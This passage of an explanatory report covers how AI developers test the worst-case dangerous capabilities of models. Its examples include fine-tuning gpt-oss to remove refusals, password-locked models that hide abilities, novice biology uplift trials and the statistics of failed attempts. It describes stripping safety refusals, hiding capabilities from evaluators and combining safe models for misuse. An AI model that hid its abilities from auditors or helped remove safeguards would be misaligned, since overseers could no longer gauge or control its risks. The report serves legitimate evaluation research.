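Running the model for longer soon brought little improvement. Over all 41 tasks, DeepSeek's model gained an average of 1.57 abilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Better handling of notes still raised its final average from 4.90 abilities to 5.62 within the same limit of 2,000 turns. As with the attempts at Meta's original prompt, the plateau applied only to one way of running the model.

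### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, tested what an attacker could train the model to do. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods.

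The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. For biology, they then used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model practised answering questions with a web browser, so the test combined further training with retrieval. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition challenges with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

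The biology scores improved substantially. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it refused to answer them, while the retrained model did better than the human expert baseline. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had made training data specifically for this weakness. They attribute most of the overall gain in biology to the removal of refusals and the use of the browser.

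Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores, and it failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. The browser provided useful information in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general agent problems, such as poor use of time, clumsy tool calls and giving up on promising approaches too early. Kang and colleagues' later results suggest that better software can partly fix the tendency to give up too early, without any training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their software was basic and that more elaborate scaffolding might have helped. Their cyber result is good evidence about training with simple tools, but much weaker evidence about training with the best tools available.

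They also tried spending more computing on the biology questions by *majority voting*, in which several copies of the model answer independently and the most common answer wins. This brought no further improvement. It would be easy to read that as a sign that longer runs are useless in biology, but majority voting can only help in a limited way. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With enough votes, the wrong answer almost always wins. If the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance that ten attempts include at least one is

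$$1-(1-0.3)^{10}\approx 97\%$$

So the test closed the route of taking the most popular answer. Actors who can check answers, or who let a single copy work for longer, have other routes.

Wallace and colleagues looked at repeated attempts in cybersecurity, where a program can often check the answer. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They think this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who privately searches published code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

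### Relying on a reference model

OpenAI did not set a score at which gpt-oss would have counted as dangerous. It compared the retrained model with o3, an earlier model of its own that it had found to be below its High capability threshold. With $C$ for capability and $T$ for the threshold, the reasoning is

$$C(\text{gpt-oss}) \le C(\text{o3}) < T$$

The study tests the inequality on the left. For the one on the right, it relies on OpenAI's earlier finding about o3, which is also an absence claim with untested routes. If someone found a better way of using o3 that put it above the threshold, the argument for gpt-oss would fail too, even if every measurement in the study was right. So would the argument for any other model that OpenAI had cleared by comparing it with o3.

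Even the left side is less secure than the study's summary implies. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on these tests, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Performing about as well as o3 is enough for the argument only if o3 was well below the threshold, and the study doesn't show how far below it was. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, which suggests that the threshold was not far away.

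A reference model is still useful because scores on biology quizzes have no obvious danger level, and comparison with a familiar model gives them some meaning. Wallace and colleagues also wanted to know how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, for which other models are the right comparison. They conclude that gpt-oss might add a little in biology without substantially advancing what was available. They did not retrain the other models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. However, they acknowledge that small additions can accumulate over successive releases.

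To rely less on the comparison with a reference model, a developer can give that model the same training and tools as the new one, and compare both with human experts on the steps that matter. Wallace and colleagues included expert baselines for several of the biology tests. These baselines support a narrower conclusion, for instance that the model finds protocol errors less reliably than experts do, but that conclusion doesn't depend on any decision about o3.

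### Abilities that training reveals

Further training can give a model a new ability or bring out one that it already has but does not show. The second case is hard to study in ordinary models, because researchers don't know in advance which abilities are hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid abilities deliberately. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the good performance without the password.

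Training on good worked answers often made it easy to recover the hidden performance. For programming and mathematics, where answers are long, a single worked answer often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred worked answers. Training on one subject usually unlocked performance on others too, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

Worked answers from a weaker model were less effective. They improved performance but often left it well below the hidden level, no matter how many Greenblatt and colleagues used. This seriously limits the method when a hazardous ability exceeds that of whoever writes the training material. Training on subjects outside the locked set was also not very effective, so an evaluator who uses only harmless stand-ins for a dangerous task may leave the dangerous ability hidden.

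An evaluator without worked answers can use reinforcement learning if somebody can tell which attempts are correct. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the programming ability this way. They had much less success in mathematics when the locked model was imitating one that solved hardly any of the problems, because the method needs some correct attempts to reinforce. In one version of the method, the model made 640 attempts per round. If one attempt in a thousand were correct, the chance that a round contained any success would be $1-0.999^{640}$, or about 47%. At one in a million, it would be about 0.06%. If reinforcement learning produces no improvement, the ability may be missing, or the model may never have displayed it during training.

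These experiments concern the direct route. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if a reasonable prompt brings it out. They exclude prompts that supply the capability, such as a translation prompt that contains a French-English dictionary. By that standard, the models that translated Kalamang with a dictionary lacked the ability to translate it. Greenblatt and colleagues also say that we may learn little from password-locked models about what tools or more extensive training could add.

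Real hidden abilities may also be harder to unlock than those in the experiments. In a small artificial task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that received it at the end. The experiments don't cover developers who deliberately make a model resist retraining to hide its abilities from auditors.

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues ran a similar check on gpt-oss by training it on a stronger internal model's successful solutions to hacking challenges. They saw no improvement. The earlier experiments suggest that if gpt-oss had a large hidden hacking ability, this training would probably have revealed some of it. But a model also gains less from solutions it can't imitate well, which Greenblatt and colleagues think is the likely reason for one of their own incomplete recoveries. Wallace and colleagues also had gpt-oss reword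 the solutions in its own style, and that didn't help either. This makes a hidden ability less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### When to stop

No one has established how much effort is enough. AISI is still working to define what it calls "minimum informative budgets" by checking when additional computing stops increasing what a model can achieve. Until then, an evaluator can make a judgment based on how the results change with effort and what resources the actor has, with a margin for whatever the tests missed.

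1. Convert the actor's resources into a test budget. The rewritten claim about infrastructure attacks gave each person $1,000 and three weeks. At AISI's average of about $10 for a run limited to 50 million tokens, $1,000 pays for roughly 100 such runs. A test with five runs would be far below what the claim allows.

2. Start with the most favourable combination that the actor could assemble: no refusals if the actor could remove them, relevant documents, good tools, and instructions to continue when the model stops. If the model reaches the threshold, the claim is false and testing can end.

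3. Otherwise, raise the budget in doublings up to the actor's limit. Remove turn limits and timeouts that the actor wouldn't face.

4. If the curve flattens, change the set-up before spending more. Read the failed runs, fix the most common cause and test again. Keep going until several different kinds of change in a row have added very little.

5. Add a margin $m$ to the best score from any set-up. With $S_j(B)$ for the score of set-up $j$ at the actor's full budget $B$, and $T$ for the threshold, the claim is supported if

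$$\max_j S_j(B) + m < T$$

A claim about an actor with modest means doesn't require a plateau. If a beginner can afford 50 million tokens and the test used that many, a curve that was still rising doesn't weaken the claim. The rise will matter later, because tokens tend to get cheaper. An evaluator can't match a state's budget, so a claim about a state has to rest mostly on the fourth step and the margin.

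When the main uncertainty is the token budget, an evaluator can extrapolate from results at smaller budgets. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, as on the simulated 32-step attack, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the score. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If that trend continued, the model would reach a threshold of 50% at around 650 million tokens. Each run would cost about $130 at AISI's prices, so someone with $1,000 could afford seven. This is only a rough check because real curves bend, but it can show when a score 20 points below the threshold is too close to be reassuring.

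The margin should reflect how much earlier improvements have added. The following gains all came from changes that did not alter the model's weights.

| Change | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for GPT-4 Turbo, twenty attempts each, corrected tests | 0.32 | 0.55 | Glazunov and Brand |
| MiMo told to continue after stopping | 32.4% | 53.3% | Kang and colleagues |
| Better handling of MiMo's notes as well | 53.3% | 67.0% | Kang and colleagues |
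| Twenty times the token budget, best current models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours | AISI |

A margin of five or ten points would not have covered any of the first three changes. Those tests started from fairly basic set-ups, and an evaluator who has already made many improvements can expect the next one to add less. So the margin can shrink during the fourth step, but only if the evaluator records what each change added. If a report gives only the final score, readers can't tell whether the last improvement added 1 point or 20. The margin can also be measured in difficulty instead of points, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

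The evaluators need testing too. A developer could give them a password-locked model without the password and see how much of the hidden performance they recover. If they recover only half, a low score they report for the real model deserves less trust. This tests their prompting and training but not their tools. To test the tools, the developer can include tasks that a comparable model has already solved in another set-up, such as the 21 tasks from Kang and colleagues that Claude Mythos Preview solved. If the evaluators can't reproduce those successes, their failure to find a capability in the real model is weak evidence that it is absent.

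The number of failed runs each set-up needs depends on the success rate the claim allows. The evaluator also has to apply the rule again whenever the developer changes the model, as the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview illustrate. For the most capable models, the evaluator may never finish the fourth step, because each new set-up keeps adding something. The developer then has no basis for arguing that the model can't do the task, and has to rely on safeguards that would work even if it could.

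## Testing what people achieve with the model's help

Tools, longer runs and further training all leave the work to the model. People can also do part of the work, and someone who is stuck on one step may need the model only for that step. The amateur in the radio example repaired eight times as many radios with a model's advice as without it, although the model could not have repaired one by itself.

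Suppose that a person working alone succeeds at step $i$ of a task with probability $a_i$ and the model with probability $b_i$. If the steps are independent and the person always relies on whichever of the two is better at the step, then

$$P(\text{team succeeds}) = \prod_i \max(a_i,\, b_i)$$

Suppose a task has two steps. A person succeeds at the first 2% of the time and at the second 90% of the time, so he completes the task in 1.8% of his attempts. The model succeeds at the first step 80% of the time but can't do the second, so it never completes the task alone. If the model does the first step and the person does the second, they complete the task 72% of the time. The model would score zero on the whole task however well it did the first step, so we can't tell from that score how much it would help this person.

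A person working with the model may do worse than the formula predicts, because they have to ask for the right help and recognise a wrong answer. They may do better if the person and the model correct each other's mistakes. Evaluators can measure the effect by running a controlled trial with people like the actor in the claim. They can also measure how much help an expert has to give the model before it finishes the task, or test the steps separately and work out what a person and the model could do together.

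### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other had the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block hazardous requests). Everyone worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from.

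The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that the models gave novices no uplift. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

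Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. They calculate that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

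After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five laboratory tasks together. They estimate that access to the models multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether this supports a claim of absence depends on the claim. There is fairly good support for the claim that the models do not triple a novice's success rate on such a task, but not for the claim that they do not double it, because 2 lies inside the interval. The claim that they make no difference has even less support, since the analysis gives an 86% probability that they help at least a little, although this is not proof that they help.

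The intermediate results also suggest that the models helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of these were completed by a larger share of the model group than of the group without models. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task come in order. More people in the model group started the tasks, and a lead at the start tends to carry through to later steps even if the models give no further help. The difference was clearest for growing cells, where the success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier.

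### What the laboratory trial left untested

The trial tested individual novices. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), says that it directly covers only one threat model and that researchers should begin piloting studies of expert teams. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people between these extremes, with basic university training in biology, may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of the model's help on the task of growing cells. But they recruited only people with little experience, so their data could hardly show what a trained biologist would gain.

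The participants were also inexperienced with the models. They had four hours of instruction, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to the model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging people to use them more might not have helped, though more skilful use might have.

The models date from mid-2025, and participants used them without specialised biology software or tools that automate laboratory work, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In other ways the trial was easier than a real project. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Even the nine people who completed the core tasks therefore did not show that they could carry out a whole project on their own.

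A later analysis changes the likely explanation for many of the failures. One interpretation of the trial was that novices lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from hands-on practice and is hard to convey in text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans used the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-examine one task that began with a purely computational step, choosing the right materials and method. In the original data, 56 people in the model group were recorded as having requested the right materials, and 12 as having completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

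So the success rate at the hands-on part may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. Many participants had failed at a step that a language model can in principle do by itself. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

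This affects how long the result will last. A new model does not improve anyone's manual skill, but it may well give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift, though only running one can confirm this. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that laboratory inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, so they are not independent opinions. And 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed, which suggests that manual skill was an obstacle for most of them.

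### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult problems, with or without language models, for up to 13 hours on the longest set. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four sets that experts had also taken, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

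Both studies used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so older models can't explain why the laboratory trial found less benefit. Differences between the tasks probably matter more. A model can answer a written question completely, leaving the novice only to copy the answer, but a novice has to carry out laboratory work by hand. Zhang and colleagues also gave their participants questions written by experts, which a novice could paste into the model. Hong's participants had only a goal and a list of available materials, so they had to work out what to ask. This would also explain why they went wrong on a computational step, which required no manual skill.

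Part of the gap comes from how the two studies express their results. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Hong's figure of about 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. The two kinds of ratio differ more when success is common. In the laboratory trial's cell-growing task, the model group's success rate was 1.25 times that of the internet group, while its odds of success were about 1.8 times as high. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term partly because the word leaves unclear which quantity a study estimates.

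In one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, novices did no better with models (0.53) than without them (0.58). Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, the models would otherwise have helped by finding the paper, and novices could do the rest about as well without them. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because part of the prompt was accidentally missing and some models refused to help.

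Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 and the assisted novices scored 0.25. On a virology test where assisted novices scored 28%, the latest models alone score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. The novices lowered their scores by overruling good answers or asking poor questions. A trial with people can therefore underestimate what a person could achieve by trusting the model more. An evaluator should also run the model alone on the same tasks and report both scores.

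The study has weaknesses as a trial. Ten people supplied the answers on six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random. They also knew when they had the models, as participants in such trials always do. The effect is large enough that these problems probably don't account for all of it, but the study is weak evidence of how much novices in general would gain.

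### Trials of written plans

Trials in which people only write plans are cheaper than laboratory work and can cover hazards for which no safe laboratory task exists. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran with the consultancy Nemesys Insights on a model before its release. The 527 participants, who had little relevant expertise, wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either the model or internet search alone. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

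The share of plans in which the experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. But the plans improved enough for Gupta and colleagues to call the uplift material in only one domain, the radiological. So a model can also look more dangerous when tested by itself than it proves to be when novices use it. Either the participants could not use the instruction, or internet search had already given them much of it.

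The verdict depends on a strict definition of material uplift. The model has to help both people who start from nothing and people who are revising a plan they wrote without it, and each improvement has to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. A model that helped one group a great deal and the other hardly at all would provide no material uplift by this definition. That makes the definition unsuitable for a claim of absence, because if the actor could be in either group, a clear improvement in one is enough to refute the claim.

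The choice of baseline can weaken the evidence further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for a hazardous biology task with either the developer's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial involved no laboratory work. Even a large trial with this design could show only that Beam helps novices little more than Kimi K3 does, and Beam might still help them much more than a search engine would.

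### Measuring how much help the model needs

Evaluators can instead have the model do the task and let a person help when it gets stuck. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind let an expert choose among a model's proposed next steps and measured how much help the model needed to finish. That amount shows how far the model is from finishing alone, which an end-to-end score of zero does not.

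One way to count the help is in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If the model proposes a good next step with probability $p$, picking out a good one supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Suppose that a harmless task, such as tracing a family through old parish records, takes six steps. Model A always gets three of them right, and its chances on the others are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The help it needs is

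$$\log_2 2 + \log_2 4 + \log_2 8 = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 \text{ bits}$$

Model A's chance of finishing alone is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac18 = 1/64$, or about 1.6%. Model B gets four steps right every time but has only one chance in 1,024 on each of the other two. It needs 20 bits and would finish alone about once in a million runs. In ten unaided runs, both models would probably score zero, although Model A is close to doing the task and Model B is far from it.

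The expert also needs enough proposals to choose from. At Model A's hardest step, eight proposals include a good one 66% of the time, and twenty do so 93% of the time. If none is good, the expert has to write the step himself, and the information he adds has no obvious limit. An evaluator should record such steps separately instead of converting them into bits.

A more serious limitation of the bit count is that it measures information, not skill. Picking the right one of eight parish entries supplies three bits, but knowing which one is right may take years of experience. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-assisted work, divides human effort into specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting mistakes and breaking the task into pieces. The expert here is mostly checking, and a bit count doesn't measure how hard that is.

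A test of a claim about novices should therefore have novices choose among the model's proposals. Suppose they always pick a good proposal at Model A's two easier uncertain steps but can only guess at the hardest. They would finish 12.5% of attempts, much more than the 1.6% the model finishes alone but much less than experts would finish with the same proposals. Comparing novices' choices with experts' also shows which step requires expertise.

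*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that learns to recognise when it is stuck and ask a human expert for help, and examines the trade-off between the agent's independence and how often someone has to step in. The number of interventions is easy to record, but a one-word hint and a page of instructions each count as one. Evaluators who use this number to support a claim that a capability is absent should keep the text of each intervention, so that others can judge whether the actor the claim is about could have supplied it.

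### Testing the steps separately

Evaluators often divide a task into steps and score each one. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) uses checkpoints for hacking challenges, so an agent gets credit for how far it gets. If the agent fails at the third checkpoint, the evaluators don't learn whether it could have done the later ones. *Cybench* (2024) has a mode in which the agent gets a question for each subtask in turn, whether or not it solved the previous one. This tests the later steps too, but the questions reveal where to look, which is help that a real user might not be able to give.

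A model may pass a test of each step in a task and still fail the whole task. Errors may accumulate, the model may lose track of its plan, or it may have passed the later steps only because the evaluator gave it correct results from the earlier ones. The failure is evidence that the model can't do the task unaided, but it is weak evidence that a person using the model would also fail, because a person can keep track of the plan, carry results from one step to the next and notice errors. If the actor could do this, the evaluator should treat the route as open until a test with people shows otherwise.

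Averaging a model's scores on subtasks can mislead in the other direction, by overstating what the model can do alone. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) aggregates success rates on subtasks to estimate whether a model could copy itself to other machines. If a model succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time, its average is 80%, but if the failures are independent, it completes all five steps in only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of its runs. The average is still a reasonable summary of how much the model might contribute to a team.

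If the model fails at only one step, the failure supports the claim that the capability is absent only if that step passes the earlier checks for a shared step. One of those checks is that nobody covered by the claim can supply the step's result.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that help with some steps rarely delivers the whole. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is below 1%. Improving a few of the steps leaves the total low as long as the others remain difficult. The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason not to infer danger from success on one step. But suppose that a model raises three of the seven steps to 90%:

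$$0.5^7 \approx 0.8\% \qquad\qquad 0.9^3 \times 0.5^4 \approx 4.6\%$$

With the model's help, the project still fails more than 95% of the time, but it succeeds nearly six times as often as without it. The high failure rate matters more for a claim about absolute ability, while the increase in successes matters more for a claim about uplift, especially if many people might try.

The calculation also assumes one attempt per step. With two independent attempts per step, the chance of finishing without any help from a model rises from 0.8% to 13%. Hong's participants could repeat each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks, yet few succeeded, which suggests that repeated attempts are far from independent. Someone who fails a step twice may not know how to do it. A model that explains the failure could help them do the third attempt differently, and a test that scores each step once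 would not detect that help.

Another model, as well as a person, can supply the missing contribution. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that several models, each judged safe by itself, can together complete a task that none of them would complete alone. If a claim allows the actor to use other models, the tests behind it therefore need to include them.

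### Which test to run first

Step tests are the cheapest and show where the model's help would matter. Assisted runs can then show how close the model is to finishing and what kind of person could help it finish. A controlled trial gives the most direct evidence about the actor the claim describes, but it takes the longest. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

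The METR article therefore proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, with several models in each, and using them to check whether the quicker tests predict what people can do. Between trials, developers would rely on the quicker tests for each new model, so they could be wrong for some months about what novices can achieve. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can't tighten the safeguards later, so they need the trial result before release.

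## How many failures are enough

An evaluator has to decide how many times to test each route. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will usually fail ten times in a row, so a short run of failures doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. The number of attempts needed depends on how low a success rate the developer wants to claim, how often the actor could try and how many routes the claim covers.

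### What a run of failures shows

Suppose that a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were any higher, such a run of failures would happen less than 5% of the time. (This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test.)

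| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6's ten failed attempts at the simulated 32-step network attack are therefore compatible with a completion rate of up to 26%. They rule out that the model usually succeeds, but it could still succeed about one time in five.

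Lowering the limit requires many more failures than raising the confidence. An evaluator needs 299 failures to claim a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that number to 459, while lowering the limit to 0.1% increases it to about 3,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of a security company, compares these requirements with the sizes of eight public test sets. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to rule out a 0.1% rate. If a model gave a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand, a widely used set of 520 prompts would miss this 59% of the time.

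An evaluator can still claim a low success rate after seeing one success, since one success in 473 attempts also gives a 95% upper limit just under 1%. But the evaluator has to choose the number of attempts in advance. Someone who plans 299 attempts, sees one success and then extends the test to 473 has given the model two chances to pass. If the model's true success rate is 1%, it will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The single success would also be enough to trigger stronger safeguards under Anterola and colleagues' rule.

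### When the actor can keep trying

A limit of 1% per attempt sounds low, but over 100 independent attempts it allows a $1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of at least one success. If a developer wants to claim that an actor with $k$ attempts has at most a chance $q$ of succeeding, the evaluator needs

$$n \;\ge\; k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

failures without a success. For 100 attempts and a 5% chance, that is 5,841 failures, or about 58 for every attempt the actor could make.

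Matching the actor's effort is therefore nowhere near enough. If the actor can afford 100 runs and the evaluator fails in all 100 of its own, the upper limit on the actor's chance of at least one success is 95%. In the earlier example, where the actor has $1,000 and each run costs about $10, the evaluator would need about 5,800 failed runs, costing around $58,000, to bring that limit down to 5%. That is feasible for an automated test on one task, but not when each attempt takes a volunteer eight weeks in a laboratory.

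The calculation matters most when the actor can recognise a success and failed attempts do them little harm. It also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every prompt works 1% of the time, or that one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. A user who picks one prompt at random and tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success in the first case, but only a 1% chance in the second. If someone publishes the prompt that always works, however, everyone who uses it will succeed.

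Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, examined this variation between prompts. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions. If query $i$ produces a harmful output with probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries does so is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

and often depends mainly on the few queries with the highest $p_i$. For each query, Jones and colleagues estimated this probability instead of just recording whether one answer was harmful. A failed query therefore still told them something about how close it came. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values in a small set and extended it.

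The method was tested on requests for instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most effective query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. The method is therefore useful for predicting what happens when many more people try the same thing, but it can't predict the effect of a new approach.

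### One claim about several routes

A developer who wants to claim that the success rate is below 1% on each of five listed routes can test each route at the 5% level. The developer doesn't need a stricter standard for each test, even though running five tests seems to create five chances of a mistake, provided that the claim depends on all five tests passing.

Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for buyers checking the quality of a product. His example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. If the fabric is unacceptable, at least one property falls short of its standard. The buyer can accept the fabric by mistake only if that property passes its test, which happens at most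 5% of the time. The other tests can only lower the chance of acceptance. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*.

The same argument applies to routes. If the developer's claim is false, at least one route has a success rate of 1% or more, and that route has at most a 5% chance of producing 299 failures in a row. This holds even if results on different routes are correlated. The risk of wrongly accepting the claim is highest when one route is just over the limit and the others have no chance of success, because then only that one route's test can show that the claim is false.

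The cost is a loss of *power*, the chance that a test supports a claim when the claim is true. Suppose that the true rate is 0.1% on all five routes, well below the limit. The chance of 299 failures on one route is about 74%, but the chance of 299 failures on all five is only

$$0.999^{\,5\times 299} \approx 22\%$$

if the routes are independent. A developer with a true claim would therefore fail to support it almost four times out of five. Planning more attempts and allowing a few successes helps considerably:

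| Successes allowed per route | Attempts per route | Chance that one route passes | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 65% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 88% |

Each row keeps the risk of a false claim at 5% or less.

An actor could also try every route. If each has a success rate just under 1%, the chance that at least one works could be nearly 5%, so the developer may prefer to make a claim about the combined chance. To test that claim, the evaluator can group the attempts into rounds of one attempt per route. If 299 independent rounds produce no successes, the upper limit on the chance of any success in a round is just under 1%. A result with no successes therefore supports the stronger claim without extra attempts. This doesn't hold for the lower rows of the table, because the few successes permitted on each route add up.

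Attempts on one route sometimes provide information about another. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) analyses how many tests an evaluator needs to estimate a model's performance in several environments. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of environments. If they overlap enough, the evaluator can reweight one shared sample for each environment, and the number of tests grows much more slowly. Two search tools that return mostly the same documents might share a sample this way, but a search tool and a retrained model probably could not.

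### Separate claims about several capabilities

The risk of a false claim grows when a developer tests ten capabilities and announces the absence of each one that passes, because every test is another chance to make one. If the true rates were all exactly at the limit and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false claim would be $1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$.

Drug regulators face the reverse of this problem, because a company that measures many outcomes is likely to find an apparent benefit in one of them by luck. The US FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates that ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% risk of a false positive, carry a risk of about 22% that at least one will be a false positive. The risk does not grow in this way when a drug has to succeed on every outcome, so an earlier FDA draft lists that design among the cases that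 need no statistical adjustment.

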